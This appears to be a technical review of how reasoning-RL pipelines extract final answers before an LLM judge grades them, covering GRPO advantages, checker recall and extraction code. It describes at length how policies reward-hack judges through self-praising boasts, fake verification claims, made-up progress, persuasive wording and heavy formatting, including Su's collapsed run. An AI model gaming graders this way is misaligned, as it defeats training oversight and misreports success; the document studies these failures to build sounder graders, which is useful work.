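# Extracting the final answer before an LLM judge grades it in reasoning reinforcement learning

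## Why language models grade answers in reasoning training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, a grader compares that answer with the stored one, and the training algorithm makes responses with matching answers more likely. Older reinforcement learning for chat assistants scored responses with a separate model that had learned human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a check against the known answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open language model, and credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with making the method popular through its reasoning model R1.

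*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training in which a program graded the answers to maths problems. The policy (the model being trained) had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the program could check it by rules. DeepSeek did not use neural-network graders in this part of the training because it had observed that policies learned to exploit them in large runs. Many later projects have nevertheless gone back to using a language model as the grader. A single training step, worked through with numbers, shows why they do this and why DeepSeek's concern still applies.

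### One training step

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in a fairly typical way. For each question, the model wrote eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It picked each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differed and often disagreed. The grader compared each final answer with the reference answer, the correct answer stored with the question, and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each batch of 1,024 questions produced 8,192 responses to grade, and nobody read them all.

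An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns the verdicts into an update. It compares each response only with the other responses to the same question, and gives it a score called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The update raises a token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. A clipping rule limits changes that would move a token's probability too far at once.

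Suppose one of eight responses gets a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the one success has an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.354, or about 2.47. If six of the eight get a 1, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.463, and each success has an advantage of about 0.54.

| Responses with reward 1, out of 8 | Advantage of each response with reward 1 | Advantage of each response with reward 0 |
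|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven for a group of eight. Some papers, including *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), divide by the full group size instead, which changes 2.47 to 2.65 and 0.54 to 0.58. With either method, a rare success on a hard question has several times as much weight in the policy update as a routine success on an easy one, and a question contributes nothing if all eight responses get the same reward.

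This is sensible as long as the rare success is real, but the formula uses only the rewards, so a grading mistake has the same effect as a real success. Suppose a question is too hard for the policy. Seven responses work through it and reach wrong answers, and the eighth is a meaningless string that the grader accepts as correct. Accepting a wrong answer, or a response with no answer at all, is called a false positive. The string gets +2.47, and each of the seven genuine attempts gets −0.35. On an easy question, next to seven correct answers, the same string would get zero because all eight rewards would be equal. False positives therefore have the most effect on questions where the policy has the fewest real successes.

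Part of this imbalance comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this effect a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO weights a small improvement by 1/√(p(1−p)) on a question that the policy answers correctly with probability p. The weight is 2 at p = 1/2, about 3 at p = 1/8, and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Dr. GRPO gives every p the same weight. But it still subtracts the group mean, so in a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of 0.875, while each of six successes gets 0.25. A single false positive on a hard question therefore still has a large effect.

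### Where rules fall short

A rule-based checker is a program that compares two answers by string or symbolic rules, without a language model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a representative checker, used for a family of open models. It standardizes the notation, compares the two expressions with the algebra library SymPy, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Such programs need little compute and are hard to sway with persuasive wording.

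These checkers' weakness is that they reject some correct answers, which are called false negatives. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. To measure both, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of four maths training sets, collected 8,000 model responses, and had the language model GPT-4o label each one as matching the reference or not. Two human annotators checked 1,000 labels across these sets and a science set, and agreed with GPT-4o on nearly all of them. The team then ran three popular checkers on the responses from one strong reasoning model.

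All three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 in every case, but their recall was lower. On Skywork-OR1, a difficult maths set, the checker that relies mainly on string matching had a recall of 0.78, so more than one in five correct answers received a zero. The two that parse mathematical notation reached 0.86 and 0.88. On a set of general science questions, recall for the three checkers fell to 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58.

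One rejected answer was to a trigonometry question that gives some facts about two acute angles and asks for the second. The reference answer is π/4, and the policy received no credit for answering 45°, which is the same angle. In another case, the reference gave the number of ways to choose four corners from n as a binomial coefficient, while the policy wrote the same quantity as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A programmer can add a rule for degrees, and another for "3 hours" against "180 minutes", but there will always be other equivalent forms to cover. The list of rules also grows as training succeeds, because stronger models solve harder questions with more complicated answers. Huang and colleagues found that recall dropped for these models.

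How much a policy loses this way depends partly on which library its developers use. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gave four widely used checkers the same answers, all of which they should have accepted, and acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but Xin found one that allowed a fixed relative error and therefore accepted any whole number that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

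The obvious remedy is a grader that can interpret degrees. A judge, in this setting, is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge's YES becomes a reward of 1 and its NO a reward of 0. The judge only has to recognise two ways of writing the same answer, without solving the problem itself. Some developers have the judge grade every response. Others use a hybrid verifier, in which the rule-based checker goes first and the judge reviews only the answers that the checker rejects. *SearchArt* (2026) uses a similar method to reward search agents, with the judge deciding cases where the rules are inconclusive.

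Huang and colleagues trained with a hybrid of rules and a small judge of 1.5 billion parameters. On their main maths set, the hybrid raised recall from 0.935 to 0.968 and lowered precision only from 0.995 to 0.986. The policy trained with it averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, against 55.0 with rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. On the science questions, where the rules had missed so much, the best hybrid gained 3.6 points. The gains are useful but modest, and they are larger where answers are messier. This fits the finding in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) that a strong judge matters most for data that is hard to verify.

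However, the judge in a hybrid verifier can only change a score from 0 to 1, so it can accept correct answers that the rules rejected but can't reject wrong answers that the rules accepted. It also grades meaningless strings that the rules have rejected, so the rules' precision doesn't protect against the judge's own false positives, which can be common. In measurements by Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 benchmark rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

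### False positives in a benchmark and in training

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 benchmark responses, of which 400 are wrong, and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The reported score is then 2 points too high, but the error has no further effect because it does not change the responses. In training, however, whatever the judge accepts becomes more common in the next batch, so a false positive rate measured before training applies to responses that the policy will soon stop writing.

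Because of this difference, *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark with a training reward attached, uses rules followed by a judge for its leaderboard but only the rules for its training reward. The rules alone accepted just 29.65% of the answers that the full procedure accepted. This calculation treats every acceptance by the judge as correct, so the rules' true recall may be somewhat higher. By this estimate, leaving out the judge denies reward to about 70% of correct answers. Whether such a large loss is justified depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

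Random grading mistakes probably do not stop a model from learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines J as 1 minus the false negative rate minus the false positive rate. As long as J is above zero, correct responses receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, and training still moves the model in the right direction, though more slowly. Experiments partly support this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which tested programming tasks, reports a best reward of 0.892 with both error rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%. The study also found no general reason to prefer precision over recall.

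A judge's mistakes, however, tend to depend systematically on features of the text, which a policy can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effects by adding errors to an otherwise exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the false negatives delayed a Qwen model's learning, but it switched to answering in Chinese and continued to improve. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy drifted into writing imitation program code with an arbitrary number as its output. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended at 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

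The advantage formula explains much of the contrast between false negatives and false positives. A policy that learns to avoid a false negative still has to answer correctly to get a reward, but one that learns to trigger a false positive does not. Once every response in a group triggers it, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and correct answers are not reinforced over wrong ones. Egashira and colleagues observed this with a checker that accepted answers close to the true one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every answer, and learning stalled.

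Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the grading instead of by doing the task. It has happened with real judges as well as with planted errors. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the policy ended up writing little except openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting. False positives do not always escalate like this. Gupta and Joshi also report an experiment in which incomplete unit tests accepted wrong programs for 800 steps without the problem growing. The dangerous errors are those the policy can trigger repeatedly across many questions.

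Whatever triggers a judge's error must be in the text the judge reads, and the policy writes part of that text. To decide whether 45° equals π/4, a judge needs only the question, the reference and three characters from the policy. The rest of the response may run to thousands of tokens. Some of them could help the judge interpret an unclear answer, but any of them could mislead it, so the training setup has to specify how much of the response the judge sees.

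## How the answer field is extracted and passed to the judge

The answer field is the marked place where the policy puts its final answer, such as the LaTeX command `\boxed{}` or a pair of answer tags. In extraction, a program copies the content of this field and discards the rest of the response before grading. In full-response grading, there is no extraction, and the judge reads the whole response, including the reasoning.

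Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, a benchmark that tests judges on 3,989 maths and science questions, cover both methods with one formula. In slightly simplified notation, the two cases are:

- Full-response grading: verdict = judge(question, reference answer, response)
- Extraction: verdict = judge(question, reference answer, g(response))

The verdict is 1 or 0, and g is the extraction function. Li and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the content of the last `\boxed{}` in the response.

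Under extraction, the response can affect the judge only through g(response). If two responses have the same content in the box, the judge gets the same prompt for both, even if one contains a careful proof and the other contains nonsense. The reasoning can still change the reward by changing what g returns, so the details of g matter a lot. Extraction also removes most of the text, since responses in VerifyBench average 4,553 tokens and an answer such as 3/10 takes only a few. Li and colleagues tested judges on both full responses and extracted answers and found that they were highly sensitive to the difference.

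### From response to reward

Suppose a response ends like this:

```
The angle is \boxed{\frac{\pi}{4}}. This agrees with the diagram.
```

The program searches for `\boxed{` and then for the brace that closes the box. If the answer itself contains braces, a search pattern that stops at the first closing brace returns only a fragment, such as `\frac{\pi`, and the judge will probably reject a correct answer. A pattern that continues to the last closing brace in the response avoids this, but if the response has two boxes, it also copies everything between them.

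Counting braces solves both problems. The program starts its count at 1 just after `\boxed{`, adds 1 for every opening brace, subtracts 1 for every closing brace, and stops at 0. In the example, the count rises to 2 at `\frac{`, falls to 1 after `\pi`, rises to 2 again, falls to 1 after `4`, and reaches 0 at the brace that closes the box. The program copies `\frac{\pi}{4}` and leaves out the sentence about the diagram.

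A program that counts curly brackets has to skip literal ones, which are written as `\{` and `\}` in LaTeX. A formula for a piecewise function can open with a `\{` that is never closed, and including it would keep the count from returning to zero. The count also stays above zero if the policy runs out of tokens inside the box, in which case there is no complete answer to copy.

A response can contain several boxes, because the policy may box an intermediate result or correct an earlier answer. If the program extracts the last box instead of the first, the judge receives the corrected answer. However, if a question has two parts and the policy boxes each separately, the program drops the first part and the judge receives only half of a complete answer. Developers can reduce this problem by asking for all parts in one box.

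The program may then clean the content by removing dollar signs, spacing commands and wrappers such as `\text{}`. Rule-based checkers depend heavily on this step, but a judge needs less of it because it can read LaTeX. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, normalized the format of extracted answers before comparing them with the reference, and allowed a numerical tolerance. Too much cleaning can destroy information. For example, if the program deletes units, 5 cm and 5 m become the same answer.

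Finally, the program puts the cleaned answer into the judge's prompt. A real example comes from General-Reasoner, a project that trained models on questions from many subjects. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, trained a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to receive the question, the reference answer and a short answer extracted from the response. The model card from TIGER-Lab, the group that released this judge, shows the prompt with a sample question. With the mathematical notation simplified, the filled-in fields are:

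```
### Question: Factor the following quadratic: 3x^3 + 69x^2/2 - 36x - 810
### Ground Truth Answer: 3(2x-9)(x+6)(x+10)/2
### Student Answer: (3/2)(x+6)(2x-9)(x+10)
```

(The expression is actually a cubic, but the two factorizations match.) An instruction to verify the student's answer follows these fields. The "student" is the policy, and the last field holds only what the program extracted. The judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a true or false label.

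The judge's prompt includes the question because the judge may need it to tell whether two answers are equivalent. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the reference gives a line as x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t, and the policy answered "4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t". The question asks for a vector parametric equation, so the three expressions are clearly the coordinates, and the judge accepted them. It also accepted 4.9 N·m for 4.9 J.

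In another of their examples, the extracted answer is a full sentence giving the partial pressures of ethanol and 1-propanol. Extraction does not guarantee that the judge sees only a number or a formula, because the brace-counting program copies whatever is in the box, whether or not it is an answer. To discourage padding, Ma and colleagues subtract 0.05 from the reward for each unit of difference in length between the answer and the reference, up to 0.5. A correct answer that is much longer than the reference therefore earns half the usual reward.

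Another program then has to turn the judge's reply into a number. The documentation page *JudgeRubric* describes the judge component of verifiers, an open-source reinforcement learning library from Prime Intellect. Under the default prompt, the judge is supposed to reply only "yes" or "no". One sample reward function returns 1 if "yes" appears anywhere in the reply, and another returns 1 only if the whole reply is "yes". The first function would give full reward if the judge replied "I cannot say yes".

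### Four designs that people call answer extraction

People also use the word "extraction" for designs that let a model read much more than the answer field. An invented response to this question shows the differences: "A bag holds three red balls and two blue ones. You take out two without putting the first back. What is the chance that both are red?" The reference answer is 3/10.

The policy generates 60 lines. The first 40 contain a neatly worked solution that multiplies 3/5 by 3/5, which is wrong because the first ball stays out of the bag. The last 20 contain claims that two other methods gave the same result and that the official solution agrees, followed by `\boxed{9/25}`.

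| Design | Policy text that a model reads during grading | What the judge compares with 3/10 |
|---|---|---|
| A program copies the answer field | 9/25 | 9/25 |
| A program keeps the last 20 lines | The claims about other methods and the official solution, and the box | The answer it finds in those lines |
| A second model extracts the answer | All 60 lines | 9/25, if the second model copies it correctly |
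| The judge finds the answer itself | All 60 lines | The answer it finds in the response |

A good judge should reject the response under all four designs, but only the first, strict extraction, hides the false claims from every model involved in grading. If the policy replaced its 60 lines with a different argument and kept 9/25 in the box, the judge's prompt would be identical.

**Keeping the end of the response.** Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used the second design in some of their training runs. They gave the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reference solution and only the last 20 lines of the response, to avoid confusing it. They also told it to base its verdict only on the final answer. This cutoff removes most of a long response, but it keeps the end, where a policy is likely to summarize its argument. It also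 doesn't limit the number of tokens, so a response with no line breaks counts as one line and reaches the judge in full.

**Using a second model to extract.** A model can find an answer in text that follows no fixed format, which a program often can't do. Yeo and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, but on reference solutions, not the policy's responses. Some of their training questions came from the web with long worked solutions. The model read each question and solution and wrote a short final answer in a box, or left the box empty if the question had no short answer. A program then copied what was in the box. The policy had not written these solutions, so training could not make them more misleading to the extractor.

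The same extractor would be easier to influence if it read the policy's responses. In the bag example, it would process the claims about the official solution before writing anything. It could also make a mistake in the policy's favor. A capable model might account for the first ball staying out and write 3/10, which would give the policy credit for an answer it never gave. The judge could not detect this because it receives only the extractor's output.

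**Letting the judge find the answer.** *xVerify* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025), which presents a family of judges for evaluating reasoning models, defines grading in two stages. The first picks the most suitable candidate from all the possible answers in a response, and the second compares that candidate with the reference answer. A single model does both, using a prompt that contains the question, the full response and the reference answer, so the final answer is not extracted before the judge sees the response.

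Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *CompassVerifier*, with judges built for both evaluation and training. Their prompts include the whole response and tell the judge to compare only the final answer and ignore any errors in the reasoning. One version also has the judge write down the answer it identified before comparing it. That makes the verdict easier to audit, but the judge has already read the reasoning by then and may not follow the instruction to ignore its errors. Strict extraction avoids this problem by removing the reasoning from the judge's input.

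More flexible designs are useful, especially in evaluation, where answers can appear in more forms than a simple program could handle. Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models on 24 datasets, using eight types of prompt, some of which did not ask for a particular answer format. To prepare their judges for this variety, they altered the final sentences in more than 1,000 ways, with different phrasings, wrappers and separators. All 14 judges were more than 95% accurate on both test sets, but the responses in those tests came from models that had not been trained against the judge.

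Flexible extraction is harder to justify in training than in evaluation. A developer who trains a policy can specify the format and withhold reward until the policy follows it, whereas someone evaluating another developer's model has to accept whatever format it uses. Early in training, some correct answers will go unrewarded because the policy will often omit the box, but this should happen less as it learns the format.

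### Missing, empty and repeated fields

Every extraction program needs a rule for responses whose answer field is missing, empty or cut off. The simplest is to skip the judge and give no reward. XTuner, an open training library, has a similar rule in its code for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. That code grades answers with a rule-based checker and gives a score of 0 when it finds nothing to compare.

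Some developers instead give a negative reward when no answer can be extracted. Ma and colleagues set it at −0.5. In one run with a rule-based checker, Yeo and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for no answer.

Whether a response without a box gets zero or a negative reward matters most on questions that the policy can't solve. Suppose that, in a group of eight responses, seven have a wrong answer in the box and one has no box. If all eight get zero, the policy learns nothing from the question. If the response without a box gets −0.5 and the others get zero, its advantage under GRPO is −2.47, and each wrong answer gets +0.35. The penalty teaches the format quickly, but it also rewards the policy for guessing rather than leaving the box out when it has no good answer.

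The third option is a fallback, the text that the extraction program passes to the judge when it finds no usable answer field. Fallbacks let the judge grade correct answers written in the wrong format, and they differ greatly in how much text they let through. General-Reasoner has a fairly narrow one, since its program also accepts a phrase such as "the solution is:" as a marker. However, a phrase has no closing brace, so the program needs another rule for where the answer ends. If it copies everything to the end of the response, the policy can add any amount of text after the phrase.

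XTuner's GSM8K code has a "flexible" mode that takes the last number in the final 300 characters of the response. This works for GSM8K, where the answers are whole numbers, but not for fractions. The broadest fallback passes the raw response to the judge. The table applies these rules to four possible endings of a response to the question about the bag, using a program that takes the last box and treats an empty box as missing.

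| End of the response | No fallback | Fallback to the last number | Fallback to the raw response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chance is 3/10", with no box | No reward | 10 | Whole response |
| "The chance is 3/10", then `\boxed{}` | No reward | 10 | Whole response |
| Cut off after `\boxed{3/1` | No reward | 1 | Whole response |
| `\boxed{9/25}`, then a correction to `\boxed{3/10}` | 3/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 |

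With the raw-response fallback, the judge sees the entire response whenever the policy leaves out the box. The program still strictly extracts the answer from every response with a proper box, so a developer who inspects only those responses would not notice the problem. If the judge is easier to persuade with a full response, leaving out the box increases the expected reward, and training will reinforce it.

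Empty fields can cause trouble even without a deliberate fallback. If the program doesn't check for them, the judge has to grade a prompt with nothing after "Student Answer". A related bug can occur in Python, where a function that finds nothing often returns `None`. Inserting this value directly into the prompt produces the word "None", which the judge could accept as correct if the question is about an equation with no solutions. It is safer to test for both cases before calling the judge.

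Full-response judges also need a rule for these cases, and developers usually write it into the prompt. Yeo and colleagues gave their judge a third verdict, "not_found", for responses with no final answer. Liu and colleagues use an "invalid" label for faulty questions, refusals, and responses that break off or repeat endlessly. About 7% of their test set has this label. Separate labels help developers see whether a policy is getting answers wrong or running out of tokens, even if both outcomes receive zero reward.

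When a response gives more than one answer, Chen and colleagues tell the judge to check whether later answers correct earlier ones, and to reject the response if the final answer is unclear. Liu and colleagues treat corrections in much the same way, but they also accept a response to a multi-part question if the policy answers every part correctly somewhere in its reasoning, even if it never collects the answers at the end. A program that copies only the last box would miss those answers.

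### What current projects and libraries use

General-Reasoner comes close to strict extraction, with its phrase-based fallback as the main exception. Its results suggest that a small judge can be useful with so little input. Ma and colleagues' judge accepted 78.7% of 50,000 answers that the larger model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. These figures cover only answers that Gemini accepted, so they do not show how often the judge accepts wrong ones.

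CompassVerifier shows that a policy can be told to box its final answer without that answer being extracted for the judge. Liu and colleagues used their judges to train a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They asked the policy to write a conclusion between tags and box the final answer inside it, and they checked that the box was present. But their published judge prompts have a slot for the whole response, in which a box makes the answer easier for the judge to find. The trained policy scored 82.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark with their 7-billion-parameter judge, compared with 63.1% with a rule-based checker. This comparison shows the value of using a model as the grader, but Liu and colleagues did not compare full responses with extracted answers.

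In Prime Intellect's verifiers library, what the judge receives depends on how each developer configures the library. Prime Intellect's *Reference* lists the parser, which processes the policy's output, and the rubric, which contains the reward functions, as separate parts of a training environment. The judge component accepts a parser for extracting answers, but its prompt calls the policy's text the "response", which could mean a short answer or a long output. The documentation also gives an example of a reward function that extracts the answer with the parser and sends only that answer to an outside service for checking.

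The library's package page, *Verifiers*, also has starter examples that skip extraction and use no judge. One compares the policy's whole last message with the reference answer, so any added explanation makes a correct answer fail. Another gives full reward if the reference answer appears anywhere in the output. That may be enough for its sample task, reversing the letters "abc", but on the question about the bag it would reward a policy that considered 3/10, rejected it, and put 9/25 in the box.

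## Manipulations that extraction removes

In principle, strict extraction stops a policy from gaining reward by writing something outside the answer field that makes a wrong answer look right. Confident reasoning, praise for its own work, tidy headings, extra length and claims to have checked the result no longer influence the judge. The argument has three premises:

1. The judge receives only the content of the answer field from the response.
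2. No other model or program that contributes to the reward reads the rest of the response.
3. The policy does not put the persuasive text inside the field.

Because responses with the same field content produce the same judge prompt, they have the same chance of acceptance, even if the judge's replies vary at random. The policy's expected reward on a question is therefore a sum over every content c that it might write in the field:

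expected reward = sum over c of P(policy writes c) × P(judge accepts c)

Text outside the field can change only the first factor, by leading the policy to a different answer.

In the question about the bag, the policy's wrong answer was 9/25. Suppose a full-response judge accepts this answer 5% of the time after a plain solution, and 30% of the time if the policy adds that the official solution agrees. Responses with the claim then receive 0.25 more reward on average, so training makes the claim more common. Under extraction, the judge may still accept 9/25 by mistake, say 2% of the time, but the claim doesn't change that rate.

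Extraction also removes differences that a developer would want the reward to reflect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a toy task in which the answer has 12 digits but the checker reads only the last two. Each prompt contains a hint with the correct last two digits and wrong digits before them. Copying the hint earns the same reward as solving the task, because the checker doesn't read the digits that differ. Similarly, a judge that sees only the answer field can't penalize wrong reasoning behind a correct answer.

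### Where the premises can fail

**Extraction may not be strict.** In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies with an extraction program that copies the last non-empty box, or the last 1,000 characters if there is no box. A short boast without a box therefore reaches the judge word for word. In one such boast, the policy claims that its advanced algorithms have shown the answer to be correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model used as the judge accepted this on 61% of problems.

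Lyu and colleagues put the boast into 2% of the policy's fine-tuning examples and another pattern into a smaller share, then ran reinforcement learning twice. The boast was the first exploit to spread in both runs. Separately, they built a judge that accepted every answer without a box, and a policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Giving no reward to answers without a box would have blocked both exploits in the form they took.

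The extractor may itself be a language model that reads the full response, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). In that paper, the extractor takes the question text and the whole response and writes down a value, which a program compares with the stored target. The extractor isn't given the target, so it can't copy the target instead of the policy's answer. It also isn't given any image that belongs to the question, which makes it harder for the extractor to work out the answer itself. Withholding images doesn't help with a written maths question, because the text contains everything needed to solve it. Praise in the response probably affects an extractor less than a judge, since the extractor gives no verdict, but the surrounding text can still influence which value it picks.

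A second reward can make the same manipulation possible again. Suppose another model reads the whole response and adds up to 0.1 for style. On a question that all eight responses get wrong, the correctness reward is zero for all of them, so the style scores alone determine the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these advantages as large as if the bonus went up to 1, so a small bonus can have a strong effect on hard questions.

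Extraction does not remove length effects that come from the training algorithm rather than the grader. The original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, so a long wrong response gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one.

**The policy may move manipulative text into the part that the judge reads.** *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper for AI agents, describes this happening during training on search tasks. To succeed, the agent had to take one write action, and a judge checked parts of its content. The agent learned to fill this action with increasingly complex code, which the judge accepted. Adding a style check solved the problem in later experiments. An answer field can be abused in a similar way if the policy can write praise or a verdict inside it.

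### Persuasive wording and judges' grades

The more strongly a policy's persuasive text affects judges, the more reward the policy loses when extraction hides that text. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this effect on judges most directly for maths in *Can You Trick the Grader?*. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors for up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. They then added seven kinds of sentences, including flattery, appeals to pity and claims that a mathematics expert had validated the solution. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without these additions.

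Telling the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before raised scores the most on average. Among the four judges that Hwang and colleagues discuss in most detail, it raised the score in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The score rose by an average of 3.55% in those 22 combinations and fell in the other two. For Qwen2.5-72B on the MATH benchmark, it rose from 3.48 to 3.59.

GPT-4o gave higher scores in only 14 of the 42 combinations of benchmark and persuasion technique, and lower scores in the other 28. When told that about 93% of people agreed with the solution, it gave lower scores on all six benchmarks. At the other extreme, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters raised the average score it gave on one benchmark from 3.07 to 4.69 when the solution came with an expert's endorsement.

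Combining two techniques had more effect. On one benchmark, the score Qwen2.5-14B gave rose from 3.02 to 3.34. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced some effects but not others, and asking it to reason before scoring tended to worsen the bias.

It is hard to predict false positives in RLVR from these figures. The judges had no reference answer, and their prompt asked about clarity and completeness as well as correctness. Even without persuasion, most judges gave the wrong solutions an average score above 3 out of 5. A rise of a tenth of a point on that scale may never turn a "no" into a "yes" when the judge can see that 9/25 is not 3/10.

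*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found much larger effects on success-or-failure verdicts, though on web browsing tasks instead of maths. It used 800 records of agents attempting tasks such as booking a hotel. Another model rewrote the agents' reasoning but left their actions and the screenshots unchanged, so any change in the verdict had to come from the reasoning. In one example, an agent clicked on March 31 when the task required March 30. After the model rewrote the reasoning to say that the agent had selected March 30, the judge changed its verdict from failure to success.

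Made-up claims of progress raised the false positive rates of two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, by 20 to 30 percentage points. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without adding any claims, raised them by 5 to 10 points. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect of made-up progress from 27 points to 18.

Hiding the reasoning altogether removes this influence, but in the same experiments it also made judges miss more real successes, by up to 13 points for one model. This problem is probably worse for web tasks than for maths, because a judge may need the agent's explanation to understand a series of clicks, while comparing a short answer with a reference takes less context.

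### Su's formatting case

Tests on fixed responses can't show whether a policy would discover these weaknesses on its own. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a run in which a policy did, against a fairly strong judge. Su was training four models with four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs, in a project on teaching models when to decline a question. In the run that went wrong, the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions.

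GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer. Its prompt was the long template, with worked examples, that OpenAI wrote for grading SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The reward was 1 for a verdict of "correct" and 0 for anything else.

After about 400 normal steps, the share of SimpleQA responses that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps, even though SimpleQA was not in the training data. On HotpotQA, the share rose from about 30% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs had such a jump.

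To check whether the policy had improved at the task, Su searched its responses for the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference. For the original model, GPT-4o accepted 5.3%, and 8.0% contained the reference. So the policy was no better at the task. About 85% of its accepted responses lacked the reference answer. Su does not explain why GPT-4o accepted only 31.3% of this sample when the training curve had reached about 95%.

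The errors were consistent, with GPT-4o accepting between 32.0% and 34.0% of the same SimpleQA responses each of the five times it graded them. The responses had become longer and more structured, with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% of responses had headings and 55% had made-up "Key context" sections, compared with at most 22% and 13% in any other run.

Su then had GPT-4o add this kind of structure to existing responses without changing the answers, and graded them again. A second test used GPT-5 to rewrite the responses. The table gives the percentage of responses that the GPT-4o judge accepted for three versions of Qwen3-4B.

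| Version and benchmark | Original responses | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on a mixture of tasks, SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained only on HotpotQA, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained on a mixture of tasks, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Trained only on HotpotQA, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

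GPT-4o's rewriting added 7.3 to 12.7 points for the versions that had not learned the exploit. The HotpotQA-only policy gained in one test and lost in the other three, which suggests that its style already suited the judge. This is good evidence that formatting matters, but the rewriting model may have corrected some answers despite the instruction, and Su doesn't report how many answers contained the reference answer after rewriting. GPT-5's larger gains could come from better formatting or from more corrections.

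Su later replaced the grading prompt with a five-line prompt for checking only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. The problem has not returned in many further runs. However, Su also lowered the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, from 0.5 to 0, cut its maximum reply from ten tokens to four, and reduced the possible verdicts from three to two. Any or none of these changes could have helped. Of the original 16 runs, 12 used the HotpotQA reward, and one of those 12 failed. If each new run had the same 1-in-12 chance of failure, 20 runs would all succeed about 18% of the time.

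The case also doesn't test extraction. Both prompts have a slot for the "predicted answer", but Su does not describe a program that puts only the final answer there. Strict extraction would have kept the headings and "Key context" sections from the judge, as long as the policy couldn't fit them into the extracted answer.

The long prompt does not always cause trouble. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, used the same template, also with GPT-4o, to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under ordinary GRPO, its SimpleQA score rose only from 18.9 to 23.6, with no sign of a sudden jump. However, they warn that weaker judges can accept very long wrong responses, leading to reward hacking.

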